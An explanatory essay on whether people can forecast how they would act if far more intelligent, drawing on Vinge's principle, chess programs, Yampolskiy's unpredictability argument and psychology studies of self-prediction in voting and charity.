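# Can people predict how they would act if they were far more intelligent?

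## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

People often say what they would do if they were much more intelligent. They might say that they would give up their job and cure diseases, or that they would stop caring about money or status. These are self-predictions, meaning forecasts people make of their own future or hypothetical behaviour. Psychologists have for decades compared self-predictions with what people later did. Philosophers have asked what people would want if they knew and understood more, and theorists of rational agents have asked what a weaker reasoner can know about a stronger one. All of this work bears on whether people can predict how the enhanced self would act, meaning the same person after a large gain in intelligence.

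### Acts, outcomes and aims

The sentence about the job and the diseases combines three forecasts. "I would give up my job" is an act prediction, a forecast of the particular thing an agent will do. "I would cure diseases", on its most natural reading, is an outcome prediction, a forecast of the result an agent will bring about, whatever steps it takes. Both depend on an aim prediction, a forecast of what an agent will want or value. The speaker assumes that the enhanced self would still care about sick people, and more than about pay, colleagues, free evenings, or some problem in pure mathematics that the speaker cannot now understand.

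Any of these can be wrong while another is right. The speaker may be right about the aim and wrong about the act, because the enhanced self works out that keeping a well-paid job and funding a laboratory would cure more people. The speaker may be right about the act and wrong about the outcome, because curing a disease takes patients, money and years of trials as well as thought. The speaker may also be right about the act by accident, if the enhanced self resigns for a different reason, such as to play chess.

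Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* gives an example in which someone can predict an outcome but not the acts that lead to it. A visitor to an unfamiliar city accepts a lift to the airport from a local friend. The visitor is confident before getting into the car that they will arrive, but cannot tell at each junction whether the friend will turn left, turn right or drive straight on. To be confident, the visitor must believe that the friend wants them to catch the flight, plans well enough to manage the drive, and knows the city. The visitor does not need to know the route, or even where in the city the journey starts. One reader commented under the essay that there is nothing odd about this. Anyone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature without being able to predict when the heating will switch on, because the thermostat switches the heating on and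 off to hold that temperature.

The example also shows that predicting an outcome depends on knowing the person's aim. If the visitor did not know that the friend wanted to reach the airport, the destination would be as uncertain as the turns. The visitor learns the aim easily, because the friend has just offered the lift. Someone predicting how they would act if they were far more intelligent has no such offer to rely on, and is also unsure what they would want. The prediction "I would cure diseases" can therefore be no more reliable than the prediction that they would want to cure them.

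### What could grow

From here on, intelligence means the ability to solve problems that are hard because of the thinking they require, rather than the strength, stamina or money. This definition follows *HIA and X-risk part 2*, an essay on human intelligence amplification (HIA). The essay includes mathematics and engineering, but also good judgement, creativity, memory, empathy and performance under stress. It excludes kindness, agreeableness, determination, conscientiousness and the regulation of emotion, so a person who gained only intelligence would be unchanged in these traits.

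Whether a large gain in intelligence would leave kindness or determination unchanged is a causal question, which the definition doesn't settle. The same essay lists ways a gain might change them. Intelligence may draw people towards certain activities, and people who know they have been given a gain may come to think differently about themselves, including about what work they should do. The definition also separates some traits that are hard to separate in practice. It includes empathy but not kindness, yet it is hard to picture someone with far more empathy treating other people just as they did before.

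"Far more intelligent" can then mean several different changes, and they leave different things in place.

Faster thought is the simplest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence*, describes a mind that does what a human mind does, only much faster, and *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the relevant chapter, notes that the outside world would seem very slow to it. Here "ten times" has a literal meaning: a person thinking at ten times the speed would find a fact on the internet in about a tenth of the time. Speed alone leaves a person's knowledge, habits of reasoning and starting aims untouched, so the faster person would tend to reach the same conclusions, mistakes included, but sooner. It is probably the easiest gain to forecast. Someone who wants to know what their faster self would decide in a day can, in principle, think about the matter for ten days. (Ten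 days of thought can change a person's mind, of course, and living among people who seem to move at a tenth of normal speed might change what one wants from their company.)

Many people seem to imagine being more intelligent as having a larger or more reliable memory. The essay *I can see how I am Dumb* describes how its author loses the thread of conversations, cannot recall relevant things when they are needed, and sometimes spends hours on a problem before noticing that the solution was very simple. The author expects that more intelligent people retrieve the right things faster and keep track of more at once, and that this might explain much of their advantage. People who imagine greater intelligence this way picture their present selves with some irritating faults removed. Their beliefs and wants stay the same, except for those that depended on having forgotten something.

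Gaining knowledge is another kind of change, and it does not count as greater intelligence under the definition above. New knowledge changes a person's beliefs but not their ability to draw conclusions from them. *I can see how I am Dumb* also makes this distinction, noting that a person could be much smarter than the author but behave much more irrationally because they lack knowledge the author happens to have. Everyday claims often confuse the two. For example, "If I were smarter I would see that my job is pointless" may be a guess about some fact the speaker has not yet learned.

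Bostrom calls better reasoning "quality". As the reading guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises him, a mind of higher quality can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, though it need not be faster or better at the tasks they can do. He compares this to the gap between humans and other animals, or between people who have a certain cognitive capacity and people who lack it. *Quality superintelligence*, an entry on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines such a mind as at least as fast as a typical human mind "but qualitatively much more intelligent". This definition is nearly circular and gives no obvious way to measure quality. *Superintelligence 5* also notes that it is unclear how one would multiply quality of thought by a particular factor.

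A gain in quality need not change a person's speed or stock of facts, and its definition doesn't settle what happens to their aims. Its effects are also the hardest to predict, because the forecaster cannot yet have the thoughts that would make the difference. People can see little even of how their minds work now. *I can see how I am Dumb* asks its readers to think of a car part and notice which one comes to mind first. It may be a steering wheel or a tyre, but introspection gives no hint of how the mind selected that part over another. An enhancement might well work by changing such processes.

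A claim about how someone would act if they were smarter cannot be checked unless it specifies how their intelligence would change. Suppose someone makes the remark about curing diseases, then acquires a perfect memory and keeps the job. They can reply that memory was not what they meant by "smarter". If they then come to think twice as fast and still keep the job, they can say they meant depth. Since no result could count against the forecast, none can support it. Scholarly writing can be loose in the same way. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* criticizes Bostrom's book for using three quite different conceptions of intelligence, including the ability to perform most or all of the cognitive tasks that humans can, and a measurable quantity along a single dimension. A checkable version of the everyday claim would have to name what grows, by how much, and what stays fixed, such as "if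 I could hold twice as many steps of an argument in mind, and kept my present knowledge and temperament, I would leave my job within a year."

### How large a gain

Intelligence is usually measured with tests. Test makers scale the results to have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around the mean) of 15, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. Proposals for strong enhancement, such as those that *HIA and X-risk part 2* considers, involve gains of 30 or 50 points. A gain of 30 points would take an average person to 130, a score that about 2 per cent of people exceed. A gain of 50 points would take the same person to 150, which about 1 person in 2,300 reaches if scores follow the normal curve that test makers assume.

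The starting point matters as much as the size of the gain. Both of those examples end inside the human range, the span of intelligence found among people who have lived, so researchers can study people who already score that high. Adding 50 points to a score of 130 gives 180, which about 1 person in 20 million would score on the same curve. Test makers can't calibrate a test that far out, and psychologists already doubt reported scores much above 160.

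The scale cannot express "ten times smarter" because scores rank people against one another rather than counting units of intelligence. A person who scores 140 is not twice as intelligent as a person who scores 70, and a score of 1,000 would be meaningless. The tests also do not measure everything in the definition above. *HIA and X-risk part 2* uses test scores because they are fairly easy to obtain, but acknowledges that they are far from capturing all of a person's ability to solve problems by thinking. Two people who each gained 50 points could therefore have changed in quite different ways.

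### When a forecast counts as accurate

Psychologists judge self-predictions in two ways, both covered in *The paradox of knowing* (Dunning, 2013). One is to compare a group's average prediction with what the group actually did. In a study the paper describes, 90 per cent of eligible students in a large psychology class said they would vote in a coming US presidential election, but only 61 per cent did, so the group overestimated its turnout by 29 percentage points.

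The other way to judge forecasts is to ask whether they distinguish people who will act from people who won't. Dunning points out that the students might have overestimated their chances of voting even if those who said yes were much more likely to vote than those who said no. Researchers measure this with a correlation, which is 0 when the forecasts carry no information about who will act and 1 when they sort people perfectly. In one of his voting studies, the correlation between people's forecasts about themselves and their behavior was 0.51, so the forecasts were informative but far from perfect.

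A forecast can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose that 60 people in a group of 100 say they will give to a charity, and 60 people give. The average is exactly right. But if 36 of the givers had said yes and 24 had said no, then 60 per cent of those who said yes gave, and so did 60 per cent of those who said no. The correlation is 0, so a person's answer didn't help predict whether that person would give. Now suppose that 90 of the 100 say yes, and 60 of those 90 give, but none of the other 10 do. The predicted average is 30 points too high, but everyone who said no was right, and the correlation is about 0.41.

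Both measures need a group of people and a record of what each of them did. A single remark about the enhanced self has neither. At most, we can use the record of its reference class, a set of similar past cases whose results serve as the starting point for a forecast, but the forecast then depends heavily on which cases count as similar. Aims are harder to score than acts and outcomes, which leave traces such as a resignation letter or a cured patient. *This Examined Life*, a review of research on self-knowledge, defines accuracy as the match between a judgement and reality, and warns that psychologists have found it notoriously hard to measure. Judgements about aims can't be checked against anything like an electoral roll.

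### Why nobody has tested it directly

The most direct test would be to ask people how they would act with 50 more IQ points, raise their intelligence by that much, and observe what they do. Nobody has done this because nobody knows how to raise a person's intelligence that much. The method that *HIA and X-risk part 2* presents as most likely to work would not make the test possible, because it acts on the genes of future children. Those children would never have been less intelligent adults whose predictions could be compared with their later behavior.

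Two findings suggest that the lack of a test may make people's predictions about their enhanced selves less accurate. In *Accuracy, Error, and Bias in Predictions for Real Versus Hypothetical Events*, Armor and Sackett (2006) had people predict how well they would do on tasks that they either did or did not expect to carry out. Across three experiments, those who did not expect to do the task overestimated their performance, often by a large margin. The experiments measured performance, not choices about how to live, but a person describing their enhanced self is also making predictions about a situation they never expect to face. Osberg and Shrauger (1986), in *Self-Prediction*, found that people predict their own behavior better when they consider their personal base rate, which is how often they have done the thing in the past. The enhanced self has no past record, and whether the ordinary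 self's record carries over is part of the dispute.

Every answer therefore relies on cases that only partly resemble this one, and eight are close enough to be useful. A chess player who tries to guess a stronger player's moves faces a real gap in ability. Vinge's principle applies here. As stated in *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, it holds that nobody can predict exactly what a more capable agent will do without being as capable themselves. Students who predict whether they will vote or give to charity are predicting their own actual behavior, but with no gap in ability. Adults who estimate how much their tastes and values will shift in ten years are predicting a changed self, but the change comes from time and experience rather than greater intelligence.

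Philosophers have imagined an idealised adviser, a version of a person who is fully informed and reasons without error. The gain in ability is large but hypothetical. Agents who learn what they are going to choose might then choose differently, so a prediction of one's own conduct may not stay true once one knows it. A reasoner deciding whether to approve a successor, a later and more capable agent that it will build or become, must do so without knowing exactly what the successor will do. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* links this problem to that of thinking about "your future self when it's smarter than you". Trials of drugs meant to improve thinking alter and test living people, but the changes are far smaller than 30 points. The record of very able people shows how some of those at the top of the human range have lived, although none of them rose there suddenly from the middle.

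## A chess player predicting a stronger player

Vernor Vinge's short story "Bookworm, Run!" appeared in the magazine *Analog* in 1966. Its hero is a surgically altered chimpanzee with human intelligence, according to Wikipedia's *Bookworm, Run!*. Vinge never wrote the natural sequel, about the first human to receive such a boost. He once tried something similar, but the editor John Campbell rejected it, writing, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

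Vinge describes the rejection in his collection *True Names and Other Dangers*, in a passage that Arbital's *Vinge's Law* quotes at length. He concluded that a writer should keep superhuman characters offstage, or show them only as children, in disguise, or after going senile. He thought the difficulty went beyond fiction, writing that a bright man like Mark Twain could predict television but no dog could.

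Arbital concludes from this that a character cannot be much smarter than its author, since the author would have to be that smart to know how the character thinks. Writers can partly get around this limit by planting a useful object in chapter two that the hero will need in chapter ten, choosing only puzzles that the hero can solve, or deciding that a plan which sounds brilliant will work. The novelist Larry Niven observed that an author can also spend months on a puzzle that the character solves in seconds, which makes a fast mind easier to write than a deep one.

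People who describe their enhanced selves are writing this kind of character, and they can cheat in the same ways without noticing. Someone who says "I would cure diseases" has chosen the problem and decided that their enhanced self solves it.

### The argument from copying

Vinge's principle is the non-fiction version of the rule. Chess is the clearest example because both players can see the whole board and know each other's goal. In 1997, IBM's program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5, according to the lecture slides *Chess and Informatics*. Suppose a club player claims to know how Deep Blue would play. The argument against her claim is as follows.

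1. Deep Blue plays chess better than the club player.
2. Suppose that she can work out, in any position, exactly which move Deep Blue would make.
3. She can then make that move herself, every time, in her own games.
4. Anyone who always makes Deep Blue's move plays as well as Deep Blue.
5. She therefore plays as well as Deep Blue, which contradicts the first premise. So the supposition in the second is false.

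The second premise has to cover any position, because a player who memorised the six games of the 1997 match could recite every move and still not know what to play in a new position. The third premise requires her to make the prediction while her own clock is running. As Arbital notes, the argument also applies to the people who build such a program. Once they make it stronger than themselves, they can no longer predict its moves without a machine's help. They still know how it chooses. Deep Blue's programmers knew that it would pick the moves it rated as most likely to win, so they could predict the result of a game better than they could predict the next move.

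Even if the club player can predict most of Deep Blue's moves, she is unlikely to predict a whole game. Suppose that she predicts 90 per cent of its moves and that her mistakes are independent of one another. Her chance of predicting every move in a 40-move game is 0.9 to the power of 40, or about 1.5 per cent. On average, she makes her first mistake on the tenth move. To have an even chance of predicting the whole game, she would need to predict about 98.3 per cent of moves correctly.

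Real mistakes would not be independent and would probably cluster in the difficult positions, where Deep Blue's extra strength matters most. A player who predicted its moves with 90 per cent accuracy could therefore have much less than 90 per cent of its skill. By the same arithmetic, someone who could predict each of their enhanced self's 40 largest decisions with 90 per cent accuracy would still almost certainly get at least one wrong.

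### The same odds, opposite results

A player who cannot predict Deep Blue's moves can still know something useful about it. Arbital's entry on Vingean uncertainty uses a thought experiment to show why.

Suppose that it is Deep Blue's turn and that it has 20 legal moves. A player who has no idea which it will choose can give each of them 5 per cent. Her odds are well calibrated, meaning that the things she gives 5 per cent to happen 5 per cent of the time. (This kind of calibration is cheap. A reader of Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Expected Creative Surprises* pointed out that giving heads and tails 50 per cent each is calibrated even for a coin that lands heads 99 per cent of the time.)

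A hypothetical second opponent, RandomBlue, chooses each move at random, using the probabilities the player would assign to Deep Blue's possible moves. The player therefore makes the same predictions about either opponent's next move, but she expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

A surprising move also means something different from each opponent. Suppose she gives a 60 per cent probability to an obvious recapture and 1 per cent to a move that seems to throw away a rook, and her opponent then plays the rook move. If the opponent is RandomBlue, it has picked a bad move by chance, and she should expect to win sooner. If it is Deep Blue, it has compared that move with the recapture and rated it higher, so she has probably missed something and should expect to lose sooner. Vingean uncertainty means being unsure about the acts but fairly sure about the outcome, as she is when she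 plays Deep Blue.

The same beliefs about every move can go with opposite beliefs about the result. Suppose an onlooker watches someone open a safe with a four-digit code. If the onlooker doesn't know the code, they give each digit a 10 per cent chance of coming next, whether the person at the dial is the owner or a stranger choosing at random. Yet they expect the owner to open the safe and the stranger to fail 9,999 times in 10,000. These expectations differ because the owner knows the code, and the odds on each digit don't include how the owner's digits are related to it.

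Unlike the onlooker, who doesn't know the code, the chess player has all the facts she needs, because the rules and the position settle which moves win, but she lacks the computing power to work them out. A reasoner with unlimited computing power could take her odds on the moves in every position, multiply them along every possible game to get that game's probability, and add up the probabilities of the games each side wins. The result would be the same for Deep Blue and RandomBlue, because her odds are the same for both. If that reasoner also expected Deep Blue to win more often, its beliefs would conflict, and the odds on the moves would have to change. No human can do this calculation, so a human player can assign both the same odds and still expect Deep Blue to win more often. She is right to trust Deep Blue's record over what those odds imply.

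The random player is weaker than the player it copies because of what the forecaster does not know, so a better forecaster narrows the gap. A second reader of *Expected Creative Surprises* imagined asking Kasparov for the odds on his own moves and having the random player choose its moves with those probabilities. It would be extremely strong, though another reader expected Kasparov to beat it because it would occasionally slip. If Kasparov had solved chess, he could put 100 per cent on a best move in every position, and the random player would be exactly as good as he was.

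### What belief in someone's skill predicts

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky asks what he is predicting when he says that Kasparov is a better chess player than some ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their styles apart, so if asked for either man's next move, he would give the best move he could find. His belief that Kasparov is better therefore doesn't change which moves he predicts, only the outcome he predicts. He thinks a game between them is more likely to end in a win for Kasparov than in a draw or a win for Mr. G. This is a real prediction because many possible games would count against it.

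One commenter replied that a pinball also ends up in the hole at the bottom, whatever path it takes, even though gravity isn't intelligent. Another answered that anyone who knows the odds at each bumper can work out that the ball will reach the bottom. To predict the result of Kasparov's game, a forecaster who knows the odds on each of his moves also has to know that he is trying to win.

The forecaster also needs to know how strong the opponent is. A reader of Arbital's *Deep Blue* points out that the program lost a match to Kasparov by 4 to 2 in 1996, the year before it beat him. Anyone who had predicted a win in the 1996 match because of the program's computing power would have been wrong. People are confident in Kasparov because he has won many games against players of known strength. For an enhanced self that wants to cure a disease, the opponent is the disease, and nobody knows how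 hard it will be to cure.

### Where the principle weakens

The principle applies only where there is room to play better than the forecaster can. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) as an exception. Anyone who has learned the basic strategy can play the game perfectly, so a more intelligent opponent can only draw, and the forecaster can know in advance which moves would be mistakes. According to the explainer *What is Vinge's principle?*, people can be sure that a domain has room for improvement if they keep discovering better strategies in it. By that test, chess, medicine and investment all have room, but choosing the cheaper of two identical train tickets does not.

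A much more capable agent might also do no better than a human at some hard problems. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* describes problems with one excellent solution among a vast number of equally useless ones, and no clues about where to look.

Many choices do not depend on intelligence. A club player who notices that a grandmaster always orders tea at the board can predict the next order. Ordering tea herself will not improve her chess, so the argument from copying does not apply. Similarly, people may be able to predict that their enhanced selves would speak the same first language and, if their tastes stayed the same, would avoid the same foods.

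It is hard to know which choices are only a matter of taste. Choosing a career depends partly on taste, but also on estimates of what the work would achieve, how long it would take and who else would do it. Someone who reasoned better might well change those estimates, so Vinge's principle applies much more to the prediction "I would leave my job" than to the prediction about olives.

A partial forecast may also be enough. The essay *Stopped Watches and Data Analytics* describes a working model that gives a probability to every possible move at every turn of a chess game. Most of the model's skill comes from the values that strong chess programs give to the moves, so it does not break the principle. People can also gain skill from a stronger player by studying. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) developed a way to extract new chess concepts from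 AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play far better than any human. In the later published version (2025), they gave puzzles illustrating those concepts to four top grandmasters, all current or former world champions. All four got better at solving such puzzles after a period of study.

The test was preliminary and involved only four players, but it suggests that weaker players can learn some of a stronger player's ideas without becoming as strong. They learned from AlphaZero's worked examples, but nobody has such examples from their own enhanced self. The closest substitute would be to study the decisions of more intelligent people, who may differ from the forecaster in much besides intelligence.

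Arbital calls an agent efficient if it never makes a mistake that the forecaster can predict. If Deep Blue is efficient in this sense, the club player can expect it to avoid a move that she can see loses a queen for nothing, even without examples of its play. She can also expect it to follow the best plan she can see or choose something it rates at least as highly. Similarly, "I would cure diseases by funding a laboratory" is better understood as the least a person's enhanced self would manage if it wanted cures. Even that assumes the enhanced self would never make a mistake the person could have seen, and intelligent people do make such mistakes.

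A forecaster with enough time can sometimes predict an agent that is only faster. A reader of Arbital's entry on the principle asks whether people could predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by working through its calculations on paper. They could in theory, but it would take far too long. If a program examines a million positions a second for three minutes, a person checking one position a second without rest would need nearly six years to repeat its work for a single move.

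Whether this refutes the principle depends on what one compares. A person with the program's instructions, plenty of paper and no clock can play as well as the program by running it by hand. The first premise is false for that combination, so there is no contradiction. The principle is most plausible when both sides have similar time and tools. Working on paper also requires a complete set of instructions, and nobody has the instructions for the mind they would have if the quality of their thought improved.

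Unpredictability is not a sign of greater intelligence, either. According to Arbital, an agent less capable than people can still surprise them by looking for solutions where they would not. RandomBlue is also hard to predict and easy to beat. If someone took a drug and started making choices their old self could not have foreseen, that alone would not show that the drug had made them smarter.

### What Yampolskiy's proof shows

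In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) tries to prove the principle. He defines a superintelligence as a system smarter than any person. He argues that a person who could accurately predict its decisions could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence, which the definition rules out. He concludes that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions such a system will take, even if they know its final goals.

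The proof is valid only if "its decisions" means all of them. It then shows that a person will miss at least one decision, but not that they will miss most of them or any particular one. Someone who foresaw 999 decisions out of 1,000 might still fall short of the system because the last decision was the one that mattered, and then there would be no contradiction. Yampolskiy accepts part of this. He writes that his result does not rule out statistical forecasts that do better than chance. He also cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld, which found that people can sometimes predict the large-scale behaviour of a physical process without following its details, even when there is no shortcut for predicting those details.

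He also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence. The proof doesn't establish this, and noughts and crosses is a counterexample, since there may be no surprise however large the gap is.

The step from "makes the same decisions" to "is as smart" also needs care. If a friend announces before setting off that she will take the ring road, her passenger can predict every turn without knowing the city as well as she does. The passenger has been informed of the plan and has not had to work it out. The proof therefore covers only predictions that people make through their own reasoning. Self-predictions about greater intelligence are usually of that kind, because the enhanced self is not there to ask. (Someone who did somehow learn its choice could copy it straight away, which raises problems of its own.)

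The proof shows only that nobody can forecast exactly and completely what a more capable agent will do in a domain where its extra ability matters. It does not rule out rough predictions such as "I would probably leave my job within a year", which have to be judged on other evidence.

### Options that nobody has listed

Even a beginner at chess can list every legal move, so the player facing Deep Blue could spread her odds over 20 moves and be certain that it would play one of them. A person deciding how to live has no such list, and leaving a possibility out of a forecast in effect gives it a probability of zero. Statisticians often measure surprise as the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. In base 2, a move given 5 per cent carries about 4.3 bits of surprise, and an event given zero carries an infinite amount.

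The Arbital entry *Strong uncontainability* illustrates this with someone from the 10th century who tries to guess how a person in the 20th century might cool a house. They understand the problem and have some sensible ideas, such as building somewhere colder or diverting a stream through the living room, but they do not think of air conditioning. Even if they were given a perfect act prediction, in the form of an exact blueprint of an air conditioner, they would have no reason to expect the machine to work, because they do not know how pressure is related to temperature or that electricity can drive a compressor.

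Predicting the outcome works better here. A medieval reader who knew that the owner wanted a cool house and had great means of getting one could have predicted that the house would be cool without knowing anything about compressors.

The two people in the example may be equally intelligent, but the later one has inherited centuries of other people's discoveries. The example therefore shows what extra knowledge can do, and it supports a claim about intelligence only if greater intelligence would lead to such discoveries. This makes the timing of a forecast important. Just after a gain in intelligence, the enhanced self would know only what the person already knew. The person could probably have described most of its options, although it might combine them in unexpected ways. After 20 years of research, it might have options that the person could not have understood.

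Some limits would also hold at any level of intelligence. *Strong uncontainability* gives the example of chemistry, which people understand well enough to be confident that even a very capable agent could not turn lead into gold by ordinary chemical reactions. Someone predicting how they would act if they were far more intelligent can likewise rule out many things, such as being in two cities at once.

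Conitzer goes much further in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, arguing that a superintelligent machine would probably have options that humans could not have imagined. He cannot give an example, since any option he could describe would be one that a human had thought of. Instead, he writes short fictional memoirs by humans who serve ants. In one, a fungus is destroying the colonies. The humans could develop an antifungal treatment, but the ants allow them only actions that ants can recognise, such as leading an infected ant away from the nest, so the colonies collapse.

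An ant predicting what it would do with human intelligence would presumably mention bridges and anteaters, because ants deal with those, but not antifungals. People who say they would cure diseases or stop caring about money may be making the same kind of mistake by choosing from options they can already conceive of.

However, Conitzer expressly limits his argument to humans whose brains remain roughly as they are, which excludes enhanced people. His argument also depends on the gap being as wide as the one between ants and humans. He acknowledges that a superintelligence might understand each subject only about as well as a very talented person could after a lifetime of study. In that case, people could still follow its reasons with enough effort and help. He doubts this, partly because humans appeared so recently that it would be strange if they were already close to the limit.

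That possibility is close to the truth, though, for a gain that stays within the human range. People who score 150 already exist, and they speak the same languages and live in the same towns as everyone else. Someone of average ability may not be able to follow their mathematics but can know that people do mathematics. Conitzer's worry applies more as the gain gets larger, and becomes serious only once the enhanced self is far more intelligent than anyone who has lived.

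### Predicting the result without knowing the aim

Nick Bostrom, in a comment that Yampolskiy quotes, argues that people could predict a good deal about a world run by far more capable beings if they knew what those beings valued. Such beings would bring the world close to whatever they wanted, so a short list of plausible values would give a short list of plausible futures. The same reasoning lets a weak chess player predict that Kasparov will win, and both predictions depend on the forecaster being right about the aim.

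A small mistake about the aim can ruin the forecast. In another of Conitzer's memoirs, humans breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them beside the ants' nests for the satisfaction of killing them there. Sometimes an anteater eats a significant number of ants before the humans kill it. An ant that knew the humans got satisfaction from killing anteaters near the nests might well have predicted safer colonies. Less capable humans with the same aim would have done less harm, because they could not have built the farms.

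Chess players seldom have this problem, because the rules define winning and a serious player wants to win. No rule specifies what an enhanced self should want, and a forecast of the result can be no more reliable than the forecast of the aim, as with the lift to the airport. A larger gain in intelligence might make a person more likely to succeed at curing diseases, proving theorems, getting rich or any other aim that thinking can serve, so the size of the gain doesn't help predict which aim the person would choose.

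## Students predicting their own behaviour

A club chess player cannot predict Deep Blue's moves because it plays better than she does. A student predicting whether she will vote next month doesn't face this problem, because on election day she will be about as intelligent as she is now. She will also want much the same things, and nobody has seen more of her past behaviour. If students still get such predictions wrong, people predicting how they would act if they were far more intelligent will probably make the same mistakes, as well as any caused by the gap in intelligence.

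### Flowers, votes and puzzle pieces

People usually say they are more likely than their peers to do something kind or generous. This cannot be true on average, because everyone is also one of other people's peers. Epley and Dunning (2000) pointed out in *Feeling "holier than thou"* that this pattern alone doesn't show whether people think too well of themselves or too badly of everyone else. To find out, researchers have to compare people's predictions about themselves and their peers with what people do.

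Epley and Dunning asked students whether they would buy a daffodil in an upcoming drive for the American Cancer Society. Eighty-three per cent said they would, and the students expected 56 per cent of their peers to buy one. According to the journalist Benedict Carey, only 43 per cent of the same students bought one when the drive took place five weeks later.

The two psychologists also used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate with or betray the other. Each player gains by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Of the participants, 84 per cent said they would cooperate. They expected 64 per cent of others to cooperate, and 61 per cent of players did.

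In the study of student voters, each student told a stranger, also a student, a few things about themselves, such as how interested they were in the election and how pleased they would be if their candidate won. The strangers based their peer forecasts on this information and predicted a turnout of 67 per cent.

*Why we're better at predicting other people's behaviour than our own* (Jarrett, 2012) summarises three studies in which Emily Balcetis and David Dunning tested whether people allow for their circumstances when predicting behaviour. In one, students estimated how likely they and other students would be to help a researcher pick up spilled jigsaw pieces if they were alone or in a small group. Other students then faced the real spill. People in groups tend to help less, because each takes the others' hesitation as a sign that no help is needed.

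| Act | Forecast for self (%) | Forecast for peers (%) | Did it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a charity daffodil | 83 | 56 | 43 |
| Cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma | 84 | 64 | 61 |
| Vote in a US presidential election | 90 | 67 | 61 |
| Help with the puzzle pieces, alone | about 90 | 72 | 50 |
| Help with the puzzle pieces, in a group | about 90 | 50 | 23 |

The students' forecasts for themselves were 23 to 67 percentage points too high. Their forecasts for their peers were closer but still 3 to 27 points too high in every case, so the students were not being cynical about one another.

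The puzzle results also show that people can predict a change in behaviour fairly accurately while misjudging how common the behaviour is. Students expected company to reduce other people's helping by 22 points, and it reduced actual helping by 27. But they overestimated how often others would help by more than 20 points, both with and without company. They also got the change wrong when predicting their own helping, which they thought company would not affect.

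Balcetis and Dunning found that students also overlooked how mood and anonymity would affect their own behaviour. Students whom the researchers put in a bad mood gave 23 per cent less of their fee to charity, and students who could mark their own quiz anonymously cheated more. Those making forecasts expected both effects in their peers, though they underestimated them, but expected neither in themselves.

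These are small acts that take a few dollars or a few minutes, and nearly all of them make the person who does them look good. That matters for claims about the enhanced self, because curing diseases and no longer caring about money or status would look good too. Claims about what one would never do may be even more flattering. According to Chicago Booth's *Holier Than Thou?*, Nadav Klein and Nicholas Epley later found that people think of themselves as less evil than others, rather than holier, and as less capable of extremely unethical behaviour. These are beliefs about character rather than forecasts of particular acts, but they give some reason to be more suspicious of "I would never use my intelligence to cheat people" than of "I would cure diseases".

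### Telling one person from another

People were also only slightly better than strangers at predicting whether they would vote. In the study where people's own forecasts had a correlation of 0.51 with their behaviour, Dunning found a correlation of 0.48 for forecasts by strangers who had five pieces of information about each person's view of the election. The strangers did not know what each person had forecast, but they did rely on that person's knowledge of their own opinions, because the information was self-reported.

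People who know a forecaster well can make more accurate predictions than the forecaster. Dunning cites studies in which roommates and parents were better than students at predicting how long the students' romances would last. In another study, supervisors' and colleagues' ratings of trainee surgeons predicted the trainees' final exam results better than the trainees' self-ratings did.

In *Vote Self-Prediction Hardly Predicts Who Will Vote, And Is (Misleadingly) Unbiased* (2013), Rogers and Aida compared 29,403 interviews from three American elections with public records of who voted. In their surveys before the 2008 presidential election, 84 per cent of people said they were almost certain to vote, and another 9 per cent said they probably would. In the end, 84 per cent of the sample voted. Predictions were less accurate for individuals than for the group. About 13 per cent of those who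 were almost certain to vote didn't, and more than half of the 201 people who didn't think they would vote did.

The size of the overestimate also depends heavily on who is asked. Rogers and Aida's 2009 New Jersey sample consisted of Black and Hispanic voters who had voted in 2008 but not in 2006. Two-thirds of them said they planned to vote, and 42 per cent did. So the students' error of 29 points cannot simply be subtracted from other forecasts.

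In all three elections, past voting predicted turnout better than people's own forecasts. In New Jersey, some people had missed the previous two general elections but said they would vote this time, and about 40 per cent of them did. Of those who had voted in both but said they would not vote this time, 66 per cent voted.

Rogers and Aida thought that people might not be recalling whether they had voted in the past when they predicted whether they would vote. In Wisconsin in 2011, they asked some people whether they had voted in a recent election and then asked for a forecast. They asked others the same questions in the reverse order. About 80 per cent remembered correctly, but the order made almost no difference to the forecasts, which were right 80.4 per cent of the time when the memory question came first and 80.3 per cent when it came second.

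### Why present intentions count for too much

Derek Koehler and Connie Poon proposed in 2006 that people predict their own behaviour from the strength of their intentions and adjust too little for everything else. Someone who wonders whether she will give blood, for example, finds it hard to estimate the probability but easy to tell how strongly she intends to do it. Intentions predict behaviour only moderately well, so a strong intention makes her forecast too confident.

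If this is right, it should be possible to change people's forecasts without changing their behaviour much, and vice versa. *On the psychology of self-prediction* (Poon, Koehler and Buehler, 2014) describes an experiment in which Koehler and Poon did both. They asked people how likely they were to take part in a later web survey for a student's research project. Some people were told that their help was crucial, and others that it was useful. Those told it was crucial reported stronger intentions and made higher forecasts, but this had little effect on how many took part. A reminder just before the survey opened barely changed the forecasts but substantially raised participation.

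Poon and her colleagues then looked for the bias outside the laboratory. They approached shoppers who were leaving a hardware store with supplies for a home or garden project and asked how likely they were to finish it within 30 days. Among the 130 they later reached, the average forecast was a 92 per cent chance of finishing, but 75 per cent had finished. Of the 87 who had been completely certain, 85 per cent had.

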